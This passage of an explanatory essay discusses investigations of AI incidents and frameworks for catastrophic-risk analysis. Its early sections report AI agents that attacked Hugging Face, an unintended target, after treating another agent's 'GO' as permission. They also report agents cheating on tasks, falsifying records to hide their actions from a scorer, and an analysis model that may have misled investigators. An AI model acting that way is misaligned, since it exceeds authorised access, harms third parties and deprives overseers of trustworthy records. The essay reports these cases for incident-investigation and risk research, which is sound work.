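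A CAST investigator would want to spend the most time on the advice of 27 June. The people who gave it may have thought that the agents were only doing what a hacking test required, or they may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive test. The first explanation calls for better information, and the second for a change in who can order a test stopped. OpenAI's technical report gives the advice but no reasons for it, and Mowshowitz complains that the report contains no reasoning from employees. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the reasons may still emerge.

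### Who decides where the investigation stops

METR could not look for deeper causes because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The company under investigation therefore had a large part in deciding where the search for causes stopped, as a hospital does when its own staff investigate an accident.

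The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of what agents had done. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Given these limits, the report is strongest on what the agents did and how they reasoned. It was not meant to establish why OpenAI had let the attack happen.

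On 28 July, before its investigators first went to OpenAI, METR called for independent root cause investigations of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further and asked for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and for a law requiring this if companies do not agree. Spencer mentions a similar proposal for financial accidents, and Peerally and colleagues welcomed a professional investigation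 body for British healthcare.

An independent body would solve the problem of scope, though its investigators would still use their own accident model. It would also need to be separate from the courts. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and a company that expects a lawsuit has even more reason to say little about its mistakes. But voluntary disclosure has left gaps. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, but outsiders can't look for patterns across incidents if most of them are secret.

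### Reporting incidents that involve AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for such investigations a year before the attack. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors lead most directly to the harm, and the system and contextual factors help to explain them.

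Much of the Hugging Face attack fits easily into these groups. Training that reinforced cheating is a system factor, and an impossible task is a contextual one. One agent hesitated because it recognised that Hugging Face was not its target, then made a cognitive error by treating another agent's "GO" as permission. The other agent's message was part of the context. The advice of 27 June does not obviously fit any group, because it concerns the people supervising the agent. Ezell and colleagues drew partly on an aviation scheme that has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. Investigators of AI incidents would benefit from restoring those two levels.

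The framework also links each possible cause to the evidence needed to check it, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep this material and give it to investigators on request, because public incident databases rarely contain it. The attack showed that some of this evidence may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records it examined, while experimenting with ways to hide their actions from the scorer. The falsifications it found were easy to spot, but investigators can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate and would need some records that the agent cannot alter.

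Reporting rules also set a point at which an investigation can stop. California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days for a report, which is enough to establish the basic facts but probably not to explain the incident. Ezell and colleagues noted that the third draft of the EU's code of practice called for a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final code, from July 2025, keeps this requirement. Companies that sign it must report the chain of events behind a serious incident and provide a root cause analysis of the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

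Under that wording, a company could describe only the cheating, the impossible tasks and the missing monitors. Its account of the chain of events might include the warnings from May and June, but the company would decide how far back to go. A regulator could get much of the missing information by also asking who knew about earlier signs, what they were told, and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

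## Separating the trigger, the spread and the failed defences in a global catastrophe

Researchers can study a global catastrophe before it happens by asking what would do the damage, how it would reach most of the world, and why nobody would stop it. Lists of global catastrophes are usually organised by topic instead, with separate entries for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Each topic has its own experts, so a weakness that matters to several topics may have nobody studying it.

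### A volcano and a virus

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides every catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. The paper has provided a framework for much of the research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the introduction to its 2024 reprint.

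A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's seven groups of critical systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and bodies, to ecosystems and man-made systems such as food supply and healthcare. Spread mechanisms fall into three groups: natural global processes, such as winds and ocean currents; human networks, such as air travel and the internet; and replicators, such as viruses and computer worms. A failed harvest remains a regional disaster if none of these mechanisms spreads its effects. Defences can fail because of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or problems that no single institution can solve.

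In general terms, a volcanic winter and an engineered pandemic might look like this:

| | Volcanic winter | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A very large eruption | Somebody releases a pathogen, by accident or on purpose |
| Critical system | Farming, because crops get too little sunlight | The human body, then healthcare and other services that need healthy staff |
| Global spread | Winds carry particles around the world | The pathogen copies itself and travels with people |
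| Failed defences | Countries have stored too little food, and governments block exports | A laboratory has weak safety rules, nobody enforces international standards, and countries respond late |

The eruption and the pandemic have almost nothing in common in the first three rows, but they overlap once the damage spreads to other systems. Both can interrupt the food supply, the eruption by ruining harvests and the pandemic by keeping farm workers and lorry drivers at home. Both also get worse if governments hoard supplies. Food reserves and agreements to keep trade open would therefore help in both cases, while better laboratory security would help only in the pandemic.

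Avin and colleagues note that an asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could each block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. Ways to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. An expert on asteroids alone might think these methods a poor investment compared with deflecting the asteroid, but the case for them is stronger when all three risks are counted. Avin and colleagues add that helping with many risks does not automatically make a measure a priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

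The paper places eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, but leaves out the failed defences because they would split each scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that follows cuts to veterinary monitoring calls for a different policy from one that escapes from a laboratory. This is a fair reason, but most structural causes would appear among the failed defences, so the grid can show which systems might fail without showing why the people responsible would let them. The paper's own example of a structural cause is that the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident also had the job of promoting it.

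### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks by how people could stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving the survivors unable to recover.

For each layer, they ask how a threat could get through:

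- **Prevention.** The threat may be natural. If a small group causes it, the group may not foresee the harm, may cause it by accident or may intend it. If very many people cause it, they may not know about the harm, may know but fail to cooperate, or may be fighting each other.
- **Response.** The damage may be global from the start. It may grow enormously in one or two steps, as when a few people can launch a nuclear war. Or it may grow through many small steps, as in an epidemic.
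- **Resilience.** The threat may be everywhere at once, travel with people, or hunt them down deliberately. It may also ruin the environment that survivors need, or destroy an ability that society cannot regain.

Under this scheme, a virus that terrorists release is malicious, grows in many steps and travels with people. An asteroid strike is natural, global from the start and deadly mainly because crops fail. A volcanic winter would probably be classified the same way. Each part of the classification suggests a type of remedy. Early detection is valuable against an epidemic because the damage starts small. Against a nuclear launch, it makes more sense to protect the few points where one decision can do so much harm.

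The probability of extinction from a particular risk over some period is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose c is 20 percent, g is 10 percent and e is 5 percent. Then p is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p to 1 in 2,000. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking four points off c reduces p to 0.08 percent, while taking four points off e reduces it to 0.02 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times the same money could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 percent and very hard to reduce, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other risks, the cheap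 improvements to any one layer run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three, though a small budget may do most good in a single layer.

The rule also depends on what counts as the loss. With the figures above, the probability of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 2 percent. Halving c or g reduces it to 1 percent, but halving e leaves it at 2 percent. If halving each factor costs the same, someone who wants to prevent billions of deaths, and not only extinction, has a reason to favour prevention and response.

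### When one event weakens all three layers

The formula is exact because g and e are conditional on the threat having passed the earlier layers. But halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same. They may change if one event weakens several layers, as a single storm could by stopping both gate motors at the dam.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war between major powers. Each layer of defence fails 10 percent of the time in peacetime but 50 percent of the time during a war, because governments stop sharing information, hospitals are short of staff and food reserves run down.

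| | c | g | e | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| War | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Overall | 14% | 24% | 39% | 1.34% |

If an international inspection programme worked very well in peacetime but inspectors could not travel during a war, it might halve the overall value of c to 7 percent. The probability of extinction would then fall only from 1.34 to 1.27 percent, a reduction of about 5 percent instead of 50, because the other two layers would have stopped most of the catastrophes the programme prevents. A larger share of the remaining catastrophes would happen during a war, so g would rise to 39 percent and e to 47 percent. Halving the chance of war instead would reduce the probability of extinction to 0.72 percent.

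Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model interactions between layers, and point out that these can also involve trade-offs. For instance, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Separately from the formula, they discuss conditions that weaken many defences, and leave open whether reducing those conditions does more good than working on particular risks.

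### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, argue that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular triggers. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The paper uses "hazard" for an external source of harm, whereas in STPA the word means a state of the system. An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone is an exposure. The paper gives no units or figures for the formula, which is not meant for calculation. It mainly serves as a reminder that a small hazard can be enough to cause a catastrophe if vulnerability and exposure are large. The paper cites historical research suggesting that minor shocks can bring down a civilisation that is already fragile.

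Vulnerabilities and exposures can be divided by how people came to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need for regular food. Others arise because nobody acted, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or because people acted carelessly, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops.

People also accept some dangers on purpose. Nuclear powers that are ready to launch as soon as they detect an attack accept a higher risk of accidental war to make their threat more credible. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe. This category is useful because a warning and some money may be enough for a country that has overlooked a danger, but people who have knowingly accepted one need a reason to change their minds or another way to get what they want.

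Liu and colleagues warn that removing hazards one at a time can give a false sense of safety. Humanity might defeat a pandemic and then succumb to an ecosystem collapse decades later. This warning applies less to very large hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that some imagined disasters, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable, would kill everyone however well society was organised.

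### How one shock prepares the next

A first shock can create the vulnerability that makes a second one deadly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there. The airport became so crowded that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which would have kept the two planes apart. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

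Lost capacity can also cause further losses. Suppose a health service can treat 1,000 patients a week and 900 people fall ill each week with an infectious disease, so the service can cope indefinitely. Then a flood closes some hospitals and reduces capacity to 800, leaving 100 patients untreated in the first week. If each untreated patient infects one health worker, and each sick worker reduces capacity by one patient a week, weekly capacity falls from 800 to 700, 500, 100 and then 0.

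A flood that left the capacity at 900 would have caused no lasting trouble. The time for effective help also passes well before the collapse. Adding places for 100 patients in the first week would have stopped the decline, but by the third week it would have taken places for 400. A planner who looks only at the final collapse will probably overestimate how long there is to act.

The same kind of spiral can weaken a society's ability to notice a problem or cooperate on it. If a crisis makes people distrust official information, fewer of them follow advice, the crisis gets worse, and trust falls further. This is one reason people might fail to stop a catastrophe even after it became severe.

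### Six AI catastrophes

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies both kinds of analysis to AI. The paper rates six risks on seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI's abilities or its failures
- whether people or AI systems cause it
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback loops and cascades
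- whether the harm falls on outsiders
- whether it is an immediate effect or a consequence of one

Chin also draws one pathway from source to harm for each risk and suggests where to intervene:

| Risk | Pathway | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | An attacker uses a biological design tool to make and release a pathogen | Limit the tool's abilities, and prepare for pandemics |
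| Cyberattack | An attacker uses a capable model against critical systems | Limit the model, improve defences and contain the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI builds weapons and kills everyone | Mainly before the AI exists, by halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AI replaces human workers, who lose their income and autonomy | Mainly afterwards, by managing how society uses AI and meeting people's needs |
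| Environmental harm | Data centres increase the use of carbon-intensive energy | Make computing more efficient, supply clean energy and remove carbon |
| Geopolitical conflict | A race to develop AI raises tensions until something starts a war | Manage relations between countries |

Chin uses the dimensions to derive general measures and the pathways to derive specific ones. Chin suggests that companies check who their customers are to address any intentional harm, and suggests methods including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks that involve feedback loops. The most useful result is the contrast between the two kinds of loss of control. Developers could refuse to build a superintelligent AI, but most people want AI that does ordinary work well, so society would have to manage the consequences. Chin concludes that many of the six risks are outside the control of the companies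 that build the models.

The pathways are illustrations, not forecasts. Chin describes only one pathway for each risk, gives no probabilities and takes the pathway for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction. Most of the suggested measures come from earlier research, and the paper does not test whether the dimensions help people find better measures.

### Whether two people would agree

Neither Avin and colleagues nor Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report asking different people to classify the same risks. Some of the papers' examples suggest that people's classifications would differ.

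In the section on gradual loss of control, Chin rates three dimensions as variable: whether the harm comes from an AI's abilities or its failures, whether people or AI systems cause it, and whether it is an immediate effect. Chin's summary table rates only the second as variable, listing the harm as coming from an AI's abilities and as an immediate effect. Chin also rates the harm from AI-assisted weapons as mainly confined to those involved in the activity, although most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with it. Liu and colleagues list AI among both intended vulnerabilities and indirect exposures, and they admit that the line between failing to act and acting carelessly is thin. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification, climate change could be either a harm that people do not know about or one they know about but fail to cooperate to stop.

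Some disagreements about classification are harmless because people are only imagining different scenarios. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify nuclear war once as an accident after a false alarm and once as the result of an escalating conflict. Two people who gave these answers could have avoided disagreeing by writing the scenario down first. The climate example is harder because the category may be uncertain even when the facts are clear. Analysts who treat climate change as unknown harm will ask for more research, while those who treat it as a failure to cooperate will ask for a treaty. Letting a risk belong to both categories would be safer than making people choose. The categories would then help people find remedies, but counting the risks in each one would mean very little.

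### Whether they reveal a neglected defence

Food that does not depend on sunlight is the best example of a neglected defence. The idea predates Avin and colleagues, who cite a 2015 book on it, but their scheme gives a clearer reason to fund this defence. They also drew a second grid showing which systems six possible measures would protect. Comparing the two grids can reveal a threatened system that none of the measures would protect.

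However, an empty space in such a grid is weak evidence of neglect. It may be empty because nobody has thought of a defence, because the defence exists but is not among the six, or because the combination makes no sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 critical systems in the scheme, which gives 135 combinations to check even with only the three broad groups of spread mechanisms.

The three layers of defence make it easier to see what a plan lacks. For example, a plan for engineered pandemics that covers laboratory security, vaccines and quarantine has nothing for the case in which all of these fail. Isolated shelters could fill that gap. But some researchers argue that submarine crews and remote communities already provide much of the same protection, so shelters may not be worth building. Planners who find a missing layer still have to estimate how much a new defence would add.

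A defence against one risk can increase another. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pathogen, but the same technology could help a dictator repress opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear forces whose safety depends on staying hidden. A grid that records only the risks a measure reduces would make this surveillance look better than it is.

### Harm without a clear beginning

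Slow harm fits these schemes less well than a volcano or a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have categories for harm that builds up unnoticed and for the loss of an important social ability, which might take thousands of years to end in extinction. But c in their formula is the probability that a catastrophe occurs, and it is hard to say when a gradual decline has become a catastrophe. Outside the formula, they discuss some slow changes, such as growing dependence between countries, as conditions that weaken resilience.

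Chin's pathways have a similar difficulty because each one needs a triggering event. No single event triggers environmental harm, as the paper acknowledges, while almost any event could trigger geopolitical conflict.

Liu and colleagues' approach suits slow harm best, since a vulnerability can grow for decades without any hazard. It is also the least selective. Their examples include urbanisation, inequality, distrust of governments and a global diet based on a few crops, and they give no way to tell which matters most.

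In their paper on loss of control, Barrett and colleagues suggest applying Avin and colleagues' three questions to advanced AI: which critical systems the AI would affect, how the damage would spread, and how attempts to stop it would fail. They also describe an "accumulative" loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the final failure. The trigger may then be the least informative part of the analysis, because many other events could have had the same effect.

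Chin compares gradual loss of control to the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell suddenly, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion, and recovered within half an hour. One large sell order and the automated selling that followed caused the drop. By then, traders had spent years handing decisions over to algorithms. An analysis that began with the sell order would explain why prices fell that afternoon, but not how the market had become so easy to upset.

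## Identifying causes that many risks share

With traders relying more on algorithms, many different sell orders could have triggered the crash of 2010. Some conditions contribute to several kinds of catastrophe. Finding such a condition may make it possible to reduce many risks at once, provided that it causes them and somebody can change it.

### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram shows quantities that can rise or fall, with arrows from causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. The analyst looks for loops, which are paths that lead back to where they started. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop reduces it. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing.

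At the hypothetical dam, houses on low ground downstream could create a reinforcing loop:

- houses downstream → the operator's reluctance to release water (+)
- reluctance to release water → small floods downstream (−)
- small floods downstream → how dangerous the land seems (+)
- how dangerous the land seems → houses downstream (−)

The two minus signs cancel, so each new house makes the next one more likely. A balancing loop could limit this. The operator's reluctance raises the lake (+), a higher lake brings more warnings from the safety inspector (+), and the warnings make the operator less reluctant (−). The diagram does not show which loop is stronger, but if builders work every summer and the inspector comes every five years, the reinforcing loop probably is.

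The analyst draws several risks on the same page and uses the same name for a cause wherever it appears. Any cause with arrows to several risks deserves a closer look. The houses on the low ground make overtopping more likely because the operator releases water later, and they raise the death toll if the dam fails in some other way. A rule against building there would reduce both risks, but an engineer who had studied only the gates and motors would have had no reason to suggest it.

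The analyst still needs evidence for each arrow. Counting arrows can also mislead, because splitting "war" into five boxes gives every cause of war five arrows instead of one.

### Crises that worsen one another

In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) draw diagrams of this kind for the whole world. They define a global polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. In their model, a crisis needs both slow stresses and a fast trigger. They compare a system to a ball in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a smaller trigger can knock the ball out. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included opaque mortgage-based products and banks' growing dependence on each other, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

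Crises in different systems can connect in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| Connection | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Common stress | An ageing population burdens healthcare and shrinks the workforce | Reduce the stress, or prepare both systems for it |
| Domino effect | Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response set off inflation | Put a buffer between the systems |
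| Feedback between systems | Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders into power, and their policies cut trade and worsen the turmoil | Weaken a link in the loop, or strengthen a balancing loop |

Preventing one crisis may also prevent another if the first causes the second, but not if the two only have a stress in common. An analyst who knows only that they happened together can't tell which remedy will work. Lawrence and colleagues similarly criticize the World Economic Forum's annual maps of global risks. The links on those maps come from surveys of business leaders and experts, and show which risks are likely to appear together, not which ones cause others.

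The paper argues that crises around the world increasingly happen at the same time, partly because of common stresses. But some crises would overlap by chance. The paper divides the world into eight systems. If each were in crisis one year in five, independently of the others, three or more would be in crisis together in about 20 percent of years. Evidence for common stresses would have to show more overlap than that, and the paper doesn't count how often crises overlap. It also acknowledges that exactly how today's crises connect is unclear, so its diagrams are better read as hypotheses. One hypothesis is that nationalism and hostility to globalisation matter a great deal, because many of the loops in the diagrams pass through them.

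### Root causes of twenty disasters

Researchers at the United Nations University's Institute for Environment and Human Security (UNU-EHS) analysed ten disasters from 2020 and 2021, including the Texas cold wave and the Covid-19 pandemic, in *Interconnected Disaster Risks* (O'Connor, Eberle and colleagues, 2021). The most common root causes were greenhouse gas emissions and insufficient disaster risk management. For the next edition, O'Connor, Eberle and colleagues (2022) analysed ten more disasters and found that the main root causes were poor risk governance and a tendency to undervalue environmental costs.

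UNU-EHS's *Root causes* lists eight:

- greenhouse gas emissions
- poor preparation for risks
- development that ignores its effects on the environment
- weak national or global governance
- putting profit before other social concerns
- growing demand for food, energy and materials
- unequal economic opportunities
- expansion into an area in order to exploit or control it

The institute uses "root cause" to mean an underlying factor that creates the conditions for disasters, which is closer to what "structural cause" means. For example, UNU-EHS traces the record deforestation and wildfires in the Amazon partly to global demand for meat. Farmers clear land to grow soy for animal feed, while local political decisions and weak enforcement let the clearing continue.

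Disasters can also worsen each other directly. When Cyclone Amphan struck during the pandemic, many people avoided shelters, partly because they worried about social distancing. According to the United Nations University, the cyclone then destroyed health centres, and Covid-19 cases rose sharply in some areas. Shelters with enough space might have kept the two disasters from worsening each other, which reducing emissions would not have done.

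The catalogue contains only disasters, which is an important weakness. Unequal opportunities and growing demand also exist in many places that have not had a disaster, so finding them behind a disaster does not show that they made it more likely. Comparing two coasts that had similar cyclones but prepared differently would be more informative. "Insufficient disaster risk management" also nearly restates the problem, since people can say it after almost any disaster.

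### Two causes for nearly everything

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about risks to civilisation, claims that all catastrophic and existential risks created by people are symptoms of only two underlying causes. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* is a short statement of this view.

Schmachtenberger traces many risks to two causes, and argues that a civilisation will inevitably destroy itself unless it deals with both. The first is rivalry combined with technology. When one side can win only if another loses, people have a reason to harm each other, and exponentially more powerful technology increases the damage they do, eventually enough to destroy civilisation. The second is the fragility of what people build. A power grid cannot repair itself as a forest can, and industry weakens the natural systems it depends on by using up resources and accumulating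 waste.

A longer outline from Civilization Emerging makes a slightly more cautious claim, attributing "almost all" catastrophic risks to the same underlying causes. According to the outline, tackling risks one at a time can slow them but not prevent them. Arms control shows why this might be true, since two countries that ban one weapon but remain hostile may spend the money on another. But the outline also gives perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decisions as examples of underlying causes without explaining how they relate to the original two, so it is hard to say what a risk with neither of those two causes would look like.

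The claim that rivalry and powerful technology always end in self-destruction is also much stronger than the claim that they increase risk. Neither text offers data for the stronger claim.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more limited claim. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, at least by default. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

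- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He describes four types of vulnerability:

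| Type | What goes wrong | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives are enough | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A country can win a nuclear war safely by striking first |
| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times more than they really do |
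| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users are unlucky | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

The default condition has several features that contribute to different types of risk, so it is less of a single shared cause than it seems. Better policing might stop somebody from building a bomb at home, and stronger global governance might restrain a government planning a first strike, but neither measure is likely to prevent both.

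Type 0 is a problem for Schmachtenberger's original claim about "all" risks. In Bostrom's definition, the people in charge wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, so they would go ahead even if they were cooperating fully. Ending rivalry would not prevent this. Schmachtenberger can reply that such accidents are rare, and Bostrom agrees that analysis puts the chance of a planet-destroying experiment at practically nothing, but experts sometimes miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

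Bostrom argues that the world would need real-time surveillance of everybody to be able to deal with every possible type 1 invention. He accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection against some of them. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own DNA synthesis machines.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers often divide the risks from AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm. They recommend also looking at structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's choices. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what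 set off the snow.

AI can change the structure around it, for example by helping a country track its rival's nuclear submarines. The rival might then fear losing its weapons and be tempted to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. The structure can also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

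Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest recognising a structural cause by asking whether the risk would stay much the same if one person had behaved differently. At Uber, another engineer under the same pressures might well have turned off the self-driving car's emergency brake too. This test is harder to apply to a small industry, where a single chief executive can change what all the competitors do.

The word "structural" has caused some confusion. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries, because most harms have structural causes as well as other kinds. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. But Uber's incentives can explain the engineers' decision without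 excusing it. It is therefore safer to speak of structural causes, which can contribute to both accidents and misuse, than to put whole risks in a third category.

### A race with numbers

"Rivalry" is a vague cause, but a mathematical model can make it precise. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

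- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

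The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more able one by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

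The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, it has added d to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when s × e/μ = 1/n, so:

s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is more than 1

More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely, and a greater role for ability makes it less likely. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

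| Teams | Enmity (e) | Role of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When everybody knows all the capabilities, the leading team skimps on safety if a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take the greatest risks. Extra teams do not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, a larger field is more likely to include a very capable team, which can win without taking risks.

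Nobody has measured e or μ for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggests that teams might need some precautions for their AI to work well in the real world. If so, they would have a reason to stop cutting precautions earlier than the model predicts.

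Even so, the model helps in judging Schmachtenberger's claim. The teams are rivals in every row of the table, yet the chance of disaster ranges from 0 to 83 percent. Rivalry in the model does not have to end in catastrophe, and the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much they gain by taking risks. The model also separates the parts of the cause that people can change from those they mostly can't. "Racing to the Precipice" argues that technology largely determines μ, but that countries and companies could reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, or reduce the number of teams by merging. Secrecy would make the race safer in many cases, but it can also damage trust.

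An AI race can contribute to more than one risk. According to *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a race between governments could also make a war between great powers more likely. An agreement that eased the race might therefore reduce the risk of both war and an AI disaster.

### Whether such causes are too broad

A cause that can explain any outcome is hard to test. For example, rivalry comes before wars, but companies also compete to sell safer cars. If rivalry can explain both catastrophes and their absence, no evidence can count against that explanation.

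Defenders can reply that broad claims are a starting point that researchers can narrow into testable predictions. The race model predicts that hostile competitors will take fewer precautions than friendly ones. Schmachtenberger's argument suggests that countries which ban one weapon but remain rivals will shift their effort to others. Researchers could check both predictions against past races and treaties, but none of these works does so.

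A factor that many risks share may be impossible to change. Every fire needs oxygen, but cities can't remove the air, so they prevent fires with building codes. Ambition and invention may be impossible to change too. Bostrom considers a complete halt to technological development hardly realistic, and thinks it could itself be an existential catastrophe. An analyst should therefore, like an accident investigator, look for causes at a level where somebody could decide differently.

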